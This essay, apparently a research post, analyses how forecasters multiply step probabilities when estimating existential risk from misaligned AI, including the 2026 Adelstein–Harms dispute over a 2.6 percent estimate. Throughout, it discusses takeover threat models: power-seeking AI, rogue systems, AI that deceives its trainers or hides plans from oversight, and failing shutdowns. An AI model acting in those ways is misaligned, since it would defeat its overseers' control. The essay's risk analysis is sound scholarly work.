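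*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared seven newer models' direct answers with answers calculated from their own conditional probabilities, on made-up problems with known solutions. The calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model. For claims that were true only if all their parts were, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than its calculated ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, showed average gaps of less than 2 percentage points across the main test. AI models evidently do not share a single bias, whereas Irvine's participants mostly erred in one direction.

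Most of the models also rarely commit the plain conjunction fallacy. In the English-language tests in *OptimismBench* (2026), three of five models never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, and the other two did so on 5 and 10 percent of items. Two of the three models that made no errors in English made the error on 5 percent of items in at least one other language. Small changes in wording can still matter a great deal. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev answered a classic Linda-type problem correctly in all 500 trials and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Jev may have learned the right answer to the famous version without learning the rule behind it.

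One test did multiply the probabilities of separate steps, and the product was too high. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, sets of four unrelated mathematics or trivia questions. The model gave a confidence figure for each answer. The product of these figures implied that it would get all four right between 65 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the type of question and whether all four appeared in one conversation, but it did so between 29 and 42 percent of the time.

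The reason was that the model was overconfident about individual answers. Its stated confidence averaged 90 to 98 percent, but it was right only 73 to 79 percent of the time. When it answered four mathematics questions in the same conversation, its true success rates multiplied to 37 percent, and it got all four right 42 percent of the time, so ignoring dependence alone would have made the forecast about 5 points too low. Multiplying the model's stated confidence gave 84 percent, which was 42 points too high. These were judgments about the model's own answers, and forecasters may be less sure of themselves about future events. But the experiment shows that multiplying can give too high a result. This will usually happen if a forecaster overrates each step.

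None of these experiments, with people or with AI, shows that staged forecasts are systematically too low. Yudkowsky's mechanism is possible, and the arithmetic of the 24-step example is correct, but we don't know how often forecasters make this mistake. A basic test would not take long. The forum essay estimates that four forecasters working in parallel could make about 70 forecasts in under six hours, choosing at random whether to divide each question or judge it whole. They would need to spend the same amount of time on both kinds of forecast because, as one reader pointed out, dividing a question also makes people think about it for longer.

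## Omitted routes and the choice of what to divide

A forecaster can judge every step correctly and still estimate too low a probability, because the outcome may be possible without some of the steps. Yudkowsky's remaining criticism is that people who divide an event into stages overlook the other ways it could happen.

### The term that multiplication leaves out

Let C stand for a catastrophe and S for the listed path, meaning that every step on the list comes true. The full probability of the catastrophe is

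P(C) = P(C|S) × P(S) + P(C|not S) × P(not S)

If the path ends in catastrophe, P(C|S) is 1 and the first term is the product of the step probabilities. The second term covers the omitted routes. Suppose the path has a probability of 5 percent, and catastrophe still has a 5 percent chance if any step fails. The total is then 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. This is nearly double the product because the second 5 percent applies in the 95 percent of cases where a step fails.

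Carlsmith allows one or two percentage points for omitted routes, which implies that catastrophe has only a 1 to 2 percent chance when one of his premises is false. He defends a low figure in his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Almost any story in which power-seeking AI ends in existential catastrophe includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and requires APS systems to be feasible. An omitted route would therefore mainly be one where the incentives or alignment premise is false. On his 2021 numbers, there is a 44 percent chance that one of those two is the first premise to fail. Catastrophe would have to follow in about 12 percent of those cases to double his estimate. Omitted routes would then make up half the risk, and he doubts that their share is anything close to that. The omitted route Soares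 mostly had in mind was accidental deployment.

Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave 30 percent to the six premises together and 35 to 40 percent to an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way. His figures imply a 7 to 14 percent chance of catastrophe if at least one premise is false, several times Carlsmith's. Some of the gap arises because Lifland's 35 to 40 percent also includes disasters in which AI does not seek power, such as those caused by people misusing it. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that such disasters carry about as much existential risk as losing control of AI does.

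### Lewis, Reichenbach and the dropped term

Two philosophers argued for more than twenty years over the same omission in a dispute about what makes a belief probable, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg recount in *The Probabilistic Regress* (2017). Suppose a woman thinks her train leaves at noon because a friend told her. She trusts the friend because he had looked at a timetable, and she trusts the timetable because it seemed to be this year's. Each reason is likely but not certain, and each rests on another.

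In 1929 C. I. Lewis argued that a chain like this must end in something certain, because otherwise one would have to multiply fractions without end and the probability of the original belief would shrink to zero. Hans Reichenbach replied that Lewis had left out the second term of the formula, which covers the chance that the train leaves at noon even if the friend never looked at a timetable.

Suppose each claim in a chain is 90 percent likely if the next claim is true and 20 percent likely if it is false. If the next claim has probability q, the current claim has probability 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q). Lewis's method includes only the 0.9q term.

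| Links in the chain | Lewis's product | Both terms, if the last claim is true | Both terms, if the last claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 81% | 83% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 72.3% | 55.5% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The true figure settles at two thirds, because 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = ⅔. After 30 links, whether the last claim is true hardly affects that figure, so the chain does not need to rest on a claim that is certain either.

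Bertrand Russell independently made the same mistake as Lewis in a 1948 book, and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him the next year. In 1951 Lewis said he still doubted that such a chain could yield any probability but zero, even with the correction, and that Reichenbach would have to prove it could. Reichenbach died in 1953 without publishing a proof. Atkinson and Peijnenburg later supplied examples and showed that the great majority of such chains yield a definite probability.

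The precedent doesn't show that every product is too low. Lewis's product would be right if each claim in the chain were impossible without the next, because the 20 percent would then be zero. The mistake is to treat the product as the probability of the conclusion when the conclusion could be true even if another claim in the chain is false.

### Which side has to get everything right

Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, in the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, because catastrophe requires all six of his conditions. In Soares's disjunctive model, any one of several conditions would be enough to cause catastrophe. Soares and Lifland both think safety is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

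A forecaster who finds 80 percent plausible for any step will reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome they divide into steps. Suppose safety has six independent requirements, all essential and each 80 percent likely. The chance of meeting all six is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, which leaves a 74 percent chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe is instead the outcome with six such requirements, its chance is 26 percent.

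Soares suspects that this happened to Carlsmith. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50 percent, so a list of n steps gives about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies in between. Carlsmith's three-premise version came to much less than 12.5 percent, but he had deliberately matched it to the six-step version, so it is weak evidence against Soares's rule.

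Carlsmith had also restated his argument positively, so that humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of several hopeful claims is true. Soares replies that this changes nothing, since six hopeful claims at 50 percent each put the chance of survival at 63 in 64. He wants a list of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem must be fairly easy, and the research culture must take alignment seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent.

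Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but denied that all three requirements are necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years' notice, for example, and mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. He is objecting that the product omits other routes to survival. If humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving when it misses at least one requirement, its total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.3 × 0.775, or about 46 percent, which is about twice the product.

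He also thinks that some outcomes do require several unlikely events, such as winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. People should not try to make such an outcome look likelier by recasting it as a list of ways to avoid each event. In his view, AI catastrophe has at least two separate parts, because advanced AI has to arrive and then people have to fail to survive it. Soares accepts that arguments differ in this respect, but still thinks survival has more requirements than catastrophe.

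Lifland's version of the objection comes from strategy board games, where players often aim for a position that makes winning likely instead of trying to avoid each possible loss. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody is likely to build a system that seizes power. A forecaster who pictures one dangerous system may forget how many companies and governments could build another, and so may assign too low a probability to premises that deserve a very high one. Carlsmith agrees that humanity needs to reach some such state, but he thinks forecasting a good future in general would bring in too many other questions, including misuse of AI and risks unrelated to it. Lifland answers that forecasters can leave those questions out and still ask which states would be stable enough.

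### When a list of dangers is too long

Soares's way of counting can be abused in the opposite direction, which is sometimes called the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. A person who wants an event to look likely can list many ways it could happen and slightly overrate each. If there are ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 1 percent chance, the disaster has a 9.6 percent chance. Someone who gives each route 5 percent will put it at 40 percent. Few people write such estimates down. They are more likely to say that the case for danger is disjunctive, which hides the overrating.

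Zack Davis, a writer on LessWrong, put the charge into a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir argues that AI systems may seem safe while they are weaker than humans and turn dangerous once they are stronger. If two dozen things change in between, developers must handle all of them on the first try. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, since even a 95 percent chance of handling each change leaves only a 29 percent chance of handling all 24.

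She draws a comparison with image generators. They exist, even though a skeptic could once have said that a model would have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colors go together, and that nobody could solve so many problems at once. The problems were not independent. One reader objected that developers did not get image generators right on the first try. Early generators produced bizarre pictures, which did no great harm, and developers gradually improved them. The comparison gives good reason to expect safety problems to share solutions, but little evidence about how often a first attempt succeeds.

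The 2023 essay *P(doom|AGI) is high* puts the chance of doom at about 90 percent if AGI arrives. Its author names four unsolved problems: choosing the right objectives for AI, getting AI systems to adopt them, preventing misuse, and coordinating in a world with many powerful actors. The author sees doom as the default because failure on any one of these could be fatal.

A commenter replied that this works only if each problem is dangerous by itself. Testing Soares's three requirements would mean, for example, supposing that alignment is fairly easy and that competent researchers are working on it, then asking whether having less than 20 years would still make doom highly likely. A yes requires several more assumptions, such as that AI systems would not care even slightly about human survival, so the case for many separate routes to doom is also a multi-step argument. The essay's author answered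 that humanity might have two years instead of 20. That makes the problem of time more serious, but it does not show that any of the other problems would be fatal alone.

Soares anticipated the opposite objection in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent because so much has to go right for us to survive. Some leading organization needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to see every lethal problem far enough ahead, and managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Soares concedes that these requirements are correlated, so survival is more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. But he thinks they are correlated mainly because they all depend on humanity's general competence, which he considers poor.

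In an invented example, humanity has a 10 percent chance of proving competent. A competent humanity would have a 95 percent chance of meeting each of six requirements, and an incompetent one would have a 30 percent chance. The overall chance of meeting each requirement is therefore 36.5 percent. Multiplying the six overall chances gives about 0.2 percent, but the correct chance of meeting all six is 7.4 percent, nearly all of it from the competent case. Soares says that listing more problems cannot push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about competence. This holds only if a competent humanity would be almost sure to solve each problem. At 95 percent each, a list of 24 requirements would lower the chance of meeting them all to 2.9 percent.

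One reader also noticed that Soares's list leaves out a step, because Soares assumes that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. If the AI had only a 50 percent chance of doing so, a 74 percent chance of missing some requirement would mean a 37 percent chance of catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that AI could far exceed human ability in science and engineering. He gave the example of the program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing itself. His answer supports giving the step a high probability, but a forecaster can take it into account only if the step is on the list.

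### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues also begin with survival, but they look for things that could each save humanity alone. Each of the four layers of safety in *AI Survival Stories* is one such story:

| Story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI may help to improve AI, and millions of human-level systems could be dangerous even without superintelligence |
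| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, although each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and human attempts at control put AI and humanity in conflict |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks build up over thousands of years |

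The alignment fan's 21.6 percent came from multiplying the four chances of failure. The same calculation produces 6.25 percent for a "moderate optimist" who gives every story 50 percent, and 48 percent for a "cultural plateau fan" who gives the stories 5, 30, 20 and 10 percent in the order of the table. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story 5 to 25 percent, the paper reports a total between roughly 24 and 81 percent, but the lower end should be 32 percent, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

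The paper concludes that the risk is probably at least 5 percent and that only someone unreasonably confident in the survival stories could rule out a significant danger. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. Alignment and oversight must then have at least a 75 percent chance between them to keep the risk to 5 percent, which they reach if each has a 50 percent chance. A reader who gave each of the four stories a 53 percent chance would put the risk at 4.9 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on the paper's reasons for thinking that the stories deserve less than that, and not on the arithmetic alone.

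The number of stories also affects a neutral starting estimate. The paper's basic argument has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Someone with no idea about either might give each 50 percent, which puts the risk at 25 percent. If they split each premise's failure into two survival stories and give every story 50 percent, the risk falls to 6.25 percent, even though they have learned nothing new. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no evidence either way should put the risk higher than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. He adds that any estimate is also more deeply uncertain, because people may not know all the options or possible states of the world.

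The difficulty with oversight is itself a multi-step argument. If a fatal failure has a known 0.1 percent chance each year, humanity has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the annual risk is instead fixed but unknown, and equally likely to be zero or 0.2 percent, the average is the same but the chance of lasting 1,000 years rises to 57 percent. Cappelen and colleagues note that small risks accumulate when they are not perfectly correlated, and the degree of correlation makes a large difference over 1,000 years.

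### An upper bound and its critics

Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the survival-story method has the opposite weakness to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound because he may have missed routes to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues' product is an upper bound because they may have missed routes to survival. If S now means that all four stories fail, the second term in the full formula is zero, because humanity survives if any story succeeds. The uncertain part is P(C|S), which is below 1 if something else could save humanity.

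Dung's main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which people control. Some might want to take over, but the others could stop them. Similarly, no single human has been able to destroy humanity, and large groups who might want to would have trouble coordinating. *AI Survival Stories* classifies this case as oversight, although in Dung's version people are not overseeing anything.

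Adding a fifth story that covers every other way of surviving would make the list complete. Dung thinks this solves nothing, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Forecasters can also overlook a scenario that fits an existing story when they estimate that story's probability.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their figure is an upper bound and agree to add the world with many AI systems as a fifth story. They warn that such systems might fight rather than bargain, and that the aligned ones might be weaker than the rest. But they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. By analogy, if you invite a friend to a party, you can list the usual reasons for not coming, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and if the friend stays away, it will probably be for a reason on the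 list.

This reply works better for pessimists than for optimists. Suppose the four stories account for 95 percent of humanity's total chance of survival, so the list is nearly complete:

| Forecaster | Risk if the list is complete | Risk if it covers 95% of the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 17.5% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 1.3% |

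The omission barely changes the pessimist's estimate but cuts the moderate optimist's by almost four-fifths, to well below the 5 percent that the paper treats as a cautious minimum. The moderate optimist expects humanity to survive, so even a small share of the chance of survival is large compared with the remaining risk.

### Testing a division

Forecasters disagree about what the steps should be as well as about their probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that most analyses handle disputes over the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the numbers in them through discussion or a choice of scenarios, not through explicit probabilities. Readers can still detect a lopsided division of an argument into steps by asking a few questions.

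Is each step necessary? The answer, together with whether the steps are jointly sufficient, determines what the product means:

| What the forecaster lists | What the product gives |
|---|---|
| Steps that together guarantee catastrophe, but are not all necessary | A lower bound on catastrophe |
| Steps that are all necessary for catastrophe, but may not be enough | An upper bound on catastrophe |
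| Requirements that are all necessary for safety, but may not be enough | An upper bound on safety |
| Conditions that together guarantee safety, but are not all necessary | A lower bound on safety |

Carlsmith's premises belong in the first row, and the failures of the four survival stories belong in the second. Soares presents his requirements as belonging in the third, but Carlsmith objects that not all of them are necessary. A list gives no bound if its items are neither all necessary nor jointly sufficient.

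Dung recommends combining a lower bound with an upper bound, and treating a lower bound that exceeds the upper one as proof of a mistake. But both bounds have to describe the same event. Carlsmith's report and *AI Survival Stories* use different deadlines and definitions of catastrophe, so their totals are not yet bounds on the same probability.

The total risk from several routes to catastrophe depends on how much the routes overlap. If two routes each have a 20 percent chance, the probability that at least one happens is 40 percent if they exclude each other, 36 percent if they are independent and 20 percent if they always occur together. Adding the probabilities without checking for overlap can therefore make the estimate twice as high as it should be. Dung suggests putting the routes in order and estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have not happened,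 which avoids counting any case twice.

Precautions can also link the routes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may prevent some misuse but concentrate power, while spreading access widely may do the reverse. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar link between survival stories. In their example, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Better oversight made a ban less likely, so a forecaster who raises the probability of survival through oversight must also lower the probability of survival through a ban.

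An argument that divides catastrophe into steps can be checked by dividing survival in the same way. The discussants in *a model based approach to ai existential risk* wanted to balance the view that survival needs many things to go right against the view that any of several things would be enough. Averaging the estimates from the two views would hide the disagreement. It is more useful for one person to list both the things that must all go right and the things that would each be enough, then see whether the lists are consistent.

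Suppose a forecaster gives 5 percent to a path that ends in catastrophe and 26 percent to a set of six conditions that together would guarantee safety. That leaves 69 percent unassigned, so catastrophe could be anywhere from 5 to 74 percent likely. The forecaster then has to decide what happens in futures that fit neither description, such as one in which humanity meets five of the six conditions. If the forecaster thinks all six are necessary, catastrophe is at least 74 percent likely. A forecaster who finds that figure absurd has to raise the probability of some of the conditions or accept that humanity could avoid catastrophe without them.

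## A recent estimate of 2.6% and the dispute over it

In January 2026 the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He listed five things that could prevent an AI catastrophe and multiplied the chances that each would fail. The estimate appears in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* (2026), his review of a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Adelstein considers even a 2.6 percent risk insane and wants the world to do far more about it.

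| Safeguard | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Chance that all so far have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3. More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. People see a near miss and shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

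On these numbers, ordinary training prevents catastrophe in 63 cases out of 100, and better alignment methods prevent it in another 19. Catastrophe is avoided in 10 more because superintelligence is never built, in about 5 because of a shutdown, and in less than 1 because the AI is unable to win.

The review appeared on January 20. Adelstein first gave the fifth safeguard a 30 percent chance, which makes the product 2.3 percent. He lowered that to 20 percent the same day, after learning that a personal computer might be able to run an advanced model. Max Harms replied within three weeks in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, using the corrected figures. A comment under his reply mentions a forthcoming podcast debate with Adelstein, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), which came out on February 10.

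Adelstein expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepts that the error is real, but says that each of his figures assumes the other safeguards have failed. For example, the 80 percent in the last row covers only worlds that already contain a misaligned superintelligence and have had no decisive near miss. He thinks Silver's forecast was different because if Trump had survived three stages, he would very likely have survived the rest, while a misaligned AI that nobody has stopped might still be unable to kill everyone. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

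One reader of the review asked why Adelstein combined the predictions as if they were independent. If the figures are conditional in the way he describes, combining them doesn't assume independence. Harms raises the harder question of whether Adelstein changed the figures enough.

### Whether the later figures take in the earlier failures

Harms finds his best evidence in Adelstein's reasons for trusting the third safeguard. Adelstein hopes that developers can shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviors and penalizes others, and can train it in many different environments. Harms calls this double counting, because the third safeguard matters only if the second has failed, and the second consisted largely of that kind of training.

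Several of Adelstein's other reasons are ways of detecting a misaligned AI, such as examining its internal workings, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, or building a lie detector. Harms asks how detecting the misalignment would fix it. If the discovery frightens people into stopping, that falls under the first or fourth safeguard, which Adelstein has already counted.

The charge is partly right. Adelstein told Harms that the second safeguard covers only as much training as companies would need anyway to build a powerful agent. Further training aimed at faults the tests had revealed might work where the normal amount had not. So his reason still has some force, but less than if nothing had failed yet.

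How much less depends on what counts as ordinary training. Harms first took Adelstein to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. A commenter, 1a3orn, pointed out that Adelstein was using the term loosely for the usual alignment methods, and Harms checked with Adelstein and corrected his post. The broader meaning makes the first 70 percent easier to believe, because companies no longer rely on simple RLHF, but it makes the second harder to defend, because reaching the third safeguard now means that all the usual methods have failed.

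An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, and two methods each have a 90 percent chance of working if it is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is hard. Each method then has a 70 percent chance overall. If the first fails, the chance that alignment is easy drops to 22 percent, and the second method's chance of working drops to 43 percent. A forecaster who forgot to update would still give the second method 70 percent. Adelstein may have updated, since he could believe that sophisticated methods start with much better odds than ordinary training and that 70 percent is what remains after ordinary training fails. He gives no starting figure that would show whether he did.

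The failure of ordinary training could also make a shutdown less likely, because an AI that had fooled its trainers might be good at hiding from everyone else. (It could also have the opposite effect, if the training failed in an obvious and frightening way.) The changes below are illustrations and not anyone's forecast:

| Change to Adelstein's figures | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
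| Better alignment methods fail 60% of the time, not 30% | 5.2% |
| Shutdown fails 60% of the time, not 40% | 3.9% |
| Both of these changes | 7.8% |
| Once ordinary training fails, everything after it is certain to fail | 27% |

With both changes, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, and the estimate triples. Shifts of that size are not unusual in this debate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* revised its author's estimate of 3.38 percent from just over a year earlier. But even the most extreme dependence among the later safeguards cannot raise Adelstein's estimate above 27 percent, because it does not change his first two probabilities, whose product is 27 percent.

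Harms also thinks 60 percent is far too high for the fourth safeguard, because a shutdown requires that the AI do something scary and that people notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He cites Adelstein's own statement that five things that are each 80 percent likely have only about a one in three chance of all happening. A one in three chance of shutdown would raise the estimate to 4.3 percent.

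Here Harms uses the kind of reasoning he objects to, assigning a round number to each item on a list. At 90 percent each, the same five requirements multiply to 59 percent, almost Adelstein's figure. The requirements are also probably correlated, because a more frightening AI is easier to notice and to unite against. Adelstein's figure is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the review he describes the odds as roughly a coin flip, which would raise the total to 3.2 percent.

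The fifth safeguard overlaps with the fourth. One of Adelstein's reasons for including the fifth is that an AI might need to run experiments it could not keep secret. If people noticed the experiments and stopped them, that would be a near miss followed by a shutdown, which the fourth safeguard already covers. Correcting for this overlap can't change the total much, because even if the fifth safeguard were certain to fail, the total would only rise from 2.6 to 3.2 percent.

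### Taking the outside view on every step

Adelstein is uneasy that his estimate is so far below those of people he respects. He cites estimates of about 10 percent from the philosopher Toby Ord, 20 percent from the researcher Carl Shulman and one in three from Lifland. He answers that someone who takes the outside view on each step will be unsure about many of them and still end up with a low overall probability. Taking the outside view means judging a question from general considerations, such as how similar predictions have turned out, instead of from its details.

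Harms thinks this is how people go wrong with middling probabilities. He imagines someone who treats each of the next hundred years as a separate step, since humanity has to survive superintelligence in every one. The person knows nothing in particular about 2093, so a 99 percent chance of surviving that year feels reasonable. But if they give every year 99 percent, the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which implies a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. To put that risk at 5 percent, they would have to give each year about 99.95 percent.

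Harms's calculation exaggerates the danger because it divides survival into steps, while Adelstein's makes the danger look smaller because it divides catastrophe into steps. In Adelstein's own example, a person who finds the details too hard and gives each of the five steps 50 percent gets a 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent, chance of catastrophe. Harms would prefer two steps, whether humanity builds superintelligence and, if it does, whether things still turn out fine. The same person would then get 25 percent. General uncertainty can't justify a low estimate if the estimate depends this much on the number of steps.

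That defeats Adelstein's reply to the higher estimates, but not his own estimate of 2.6 percent. He did not put every step near 50 percent, and a reluctance to give high numbers could only have affected the two failure chances he put at 90 and 80 percent. Raising both to 100 percent would bring the total to 3.6 percent. His estimate is low mainly because of the figures of 30, 30 and 40 percent, which reflect his views about AI.

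Harms's proposal to merge the second and third safeguards is a useful check on two of those figures. Together they give a 91 percent chance that developers align any AI capable of seizing power. Merging them leaves the product unchanged, but a forecaster who was comfortable giving each safeguard 70 percent might hesitate to give the combined safeguard 91 percent. Lowering the combined figure to 80 percent would raise the total from 2.6 to 5.8 percent.

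### Whether the separate 8 percent covers the other routes

Finally, Harms argues that catastrophe could happen without all five safeguards failing. People might misuse an AI that does what they want. A single rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned. Humanity might also lose control gradually, as people who refused to rely on AI fell behind those who did.

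Adelstein had already partly allowed for this. He separately estimates about an 8 percent chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two estimates don't overlap, his total is 10.6 percent. About three-quarters of that total comes from the 8 percent estimate, which is outside the five-step calculation and which he doesn't break down.

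The 8 percent estimate for misuse adequately answers the objection about misuse. Harms replies that everyone is equally dead whether the cause was a mistake or misuse, but that is a reason to quote the combined 10.6 percent rather than to reject the 2.6 percent. He concedes that his position is close to a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone defends a bold claim by retreating to one that is easier to defend, because the book is mainly about AI systems that turn against humanity.

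Harms regards anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5 percent if superintelligence is built as overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's figure for misaligned AI falls below that threshold, at 2.9 percent on the same condition (2.6 divided by 0.9). Including misuse lifts him above it if about a quarter of his 8 percent for misuse involves superintelligence.

The case of a single rogue AI system is less clear. Adelstein's calculation assumes no risk from misaligned AI in the 82 percent of cases where one of the two alignment safeguards works. If a rogue system caused a catastrophe in just 3 percent of those cases, a figure invented for illustration, it would add 2.5 percentage points and nearly double the estimate. Adelstein could answer that such a case counts as a failure of alignment, since he accepted Harms's paraphrase, in which success leaves no existential threat. But then his 70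 percent would have to cover every AI system powerful enough to be dangerous.

A comment under the review raises another possibility, that ordinary training might produce slightly humane AI systems, which would let people live but never give them a meaningful share of the future. That outcome would avoid extinction but not permanent disempowerment, and Adelstein's 2.6 percent is meant to cover both.

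He may also have omitted ways of surviving. He considered adding a figure to cover reasons for survival he had not thought of, but decided against it. Because the estimate has gaps on both sides, 2.6 percent is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the risk from misaligned AI.

### Disagreements about method and about AI

The dispute is partly about which probability to compare with the book. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and they hope people will choose not to build it. Harms therefore objects when Adelstein treats a possible ban as a reason to doubt them. Without the first and fourth safeguards, Adelstein's chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2 percent. This is a fairer comparison with the book, though it is still far from certainty.

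Most of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about AI. Adelstein puts the chance of alignment through ordinary training at 70 percent and says Yudkowsky and Soares put it at about zero. In his view, reinforcement learning pushes models toward behavior people like, and today's models are friendly as a result. They also haven't been caught planning a takeover in their written reasoning, and he thinks they aren't yet smart enough to hide such plans. He rejects the comparison with evolution because developers can anticipate new situations and train for them, whereas evolution never tried to stop humans from using birth control.

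Harms answers that models have often behaved badly, citing Microsoft's early chatbot Sydney, the flattering GPT-4o and xAI's Grok. He argues that training rewards an AI for telling people what they want to hear, and that developers may prepare it no better for future technologies than evolution prepared humans for condoms. He isn't reassured by the lack of takeover plans either, because thinking about world domination would not have helped a model do well in training. Adelstein conceded to him in private that the models had been harmless more because they weren't agentic than because they were nice.

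The best reply to Harms came from a commenter who accused him of changing the standard. Harms had asked whether Claude, Anthropic's model, holds the correct position on difficult ethical questions. The commenter said that an AI doing a person's job only has to be more ethical and easier to correct than that person, and that developers seem likely to achieve this. Harms agreed that perfection isn't necessary and called Claude "shockingly good at behaving in nice ways". He would still hold AI to a higher standard than people, because it may end up with far more power.

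Adelstein and Harms also disagree about how governments would respond to an AI disaster. Like Carlsmith, Adelstein cites the reaction to Chernobyl, and he expects an AI disaster on that scale or worse to lead to a ban. Harms points out that nuclear power continued after Chernobyl, and thinks governments would more likely close civilian AI projects and race one another with their own.

Neither kind of disagreement explains the whole gap. If ordinary training failed 95 percent of the time and Adelstein's other figures stayed the same, the risk would be 8.2 percent, close to the 7.8 percent from strengthening the dependence between steps. Making both changes gives 24.6 percent. These totals are also illustrative, but they show that accepting one side's view of training is not enough to reach that side's conclusion.

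The podcast debate did not bring the two sides' estimates closer. According to Doom Debates, its host, Liron Shapira, put the risk at 50 percent and Adelstein put it below 10, but they agreed that a global pause in AI development might be necessary. Shapira wrote under Harms's reply that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but could not explain what was wrong with the stages as well as Harms had. His other main argument was that future AI systems will contain powerful engines for achieving goals, which a friendly outward personality may not control. Adelstein's case for working on AI doesn't depend only on the risk of extinction, as *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argued that July.

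## When the step probabilities are themselves in doubt

Adelstein and Harms could not determine how much the failure of one safeguard should lower a person's trust in the next. Nobody can look up these conditional probabilities, and people estimate them badly. A forecaster can still draw some conclusions without them.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

Imagine a forecaster who knows how likely each step is overall but has no idea how the steps depend on one another. The steps cannot all be true more often than the least likely of them is. The chance that at least one step fails also cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. If a step's doubt is the probability that it is false, then

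1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all steps true) ≤ P(least likely step)

with zero as the lower limit if the doubts add up to more than 1. Five steps at 90 percent have doubts that sum to 50 percent, so the probability that all five are true lies between 50 and 90 percent. Picture 100 possible futures, with each step failing in ten of them. If all five steps fail in the same ten futures, 90 are left in which everything holds. If each step fails in a different ten, only 50 are left.

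| Steps and their overall probability | Lowest possible | Product, if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps at 60% | 0% | 21.6% | 60% |
| 5 steps at 90% | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 6 steps at 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |
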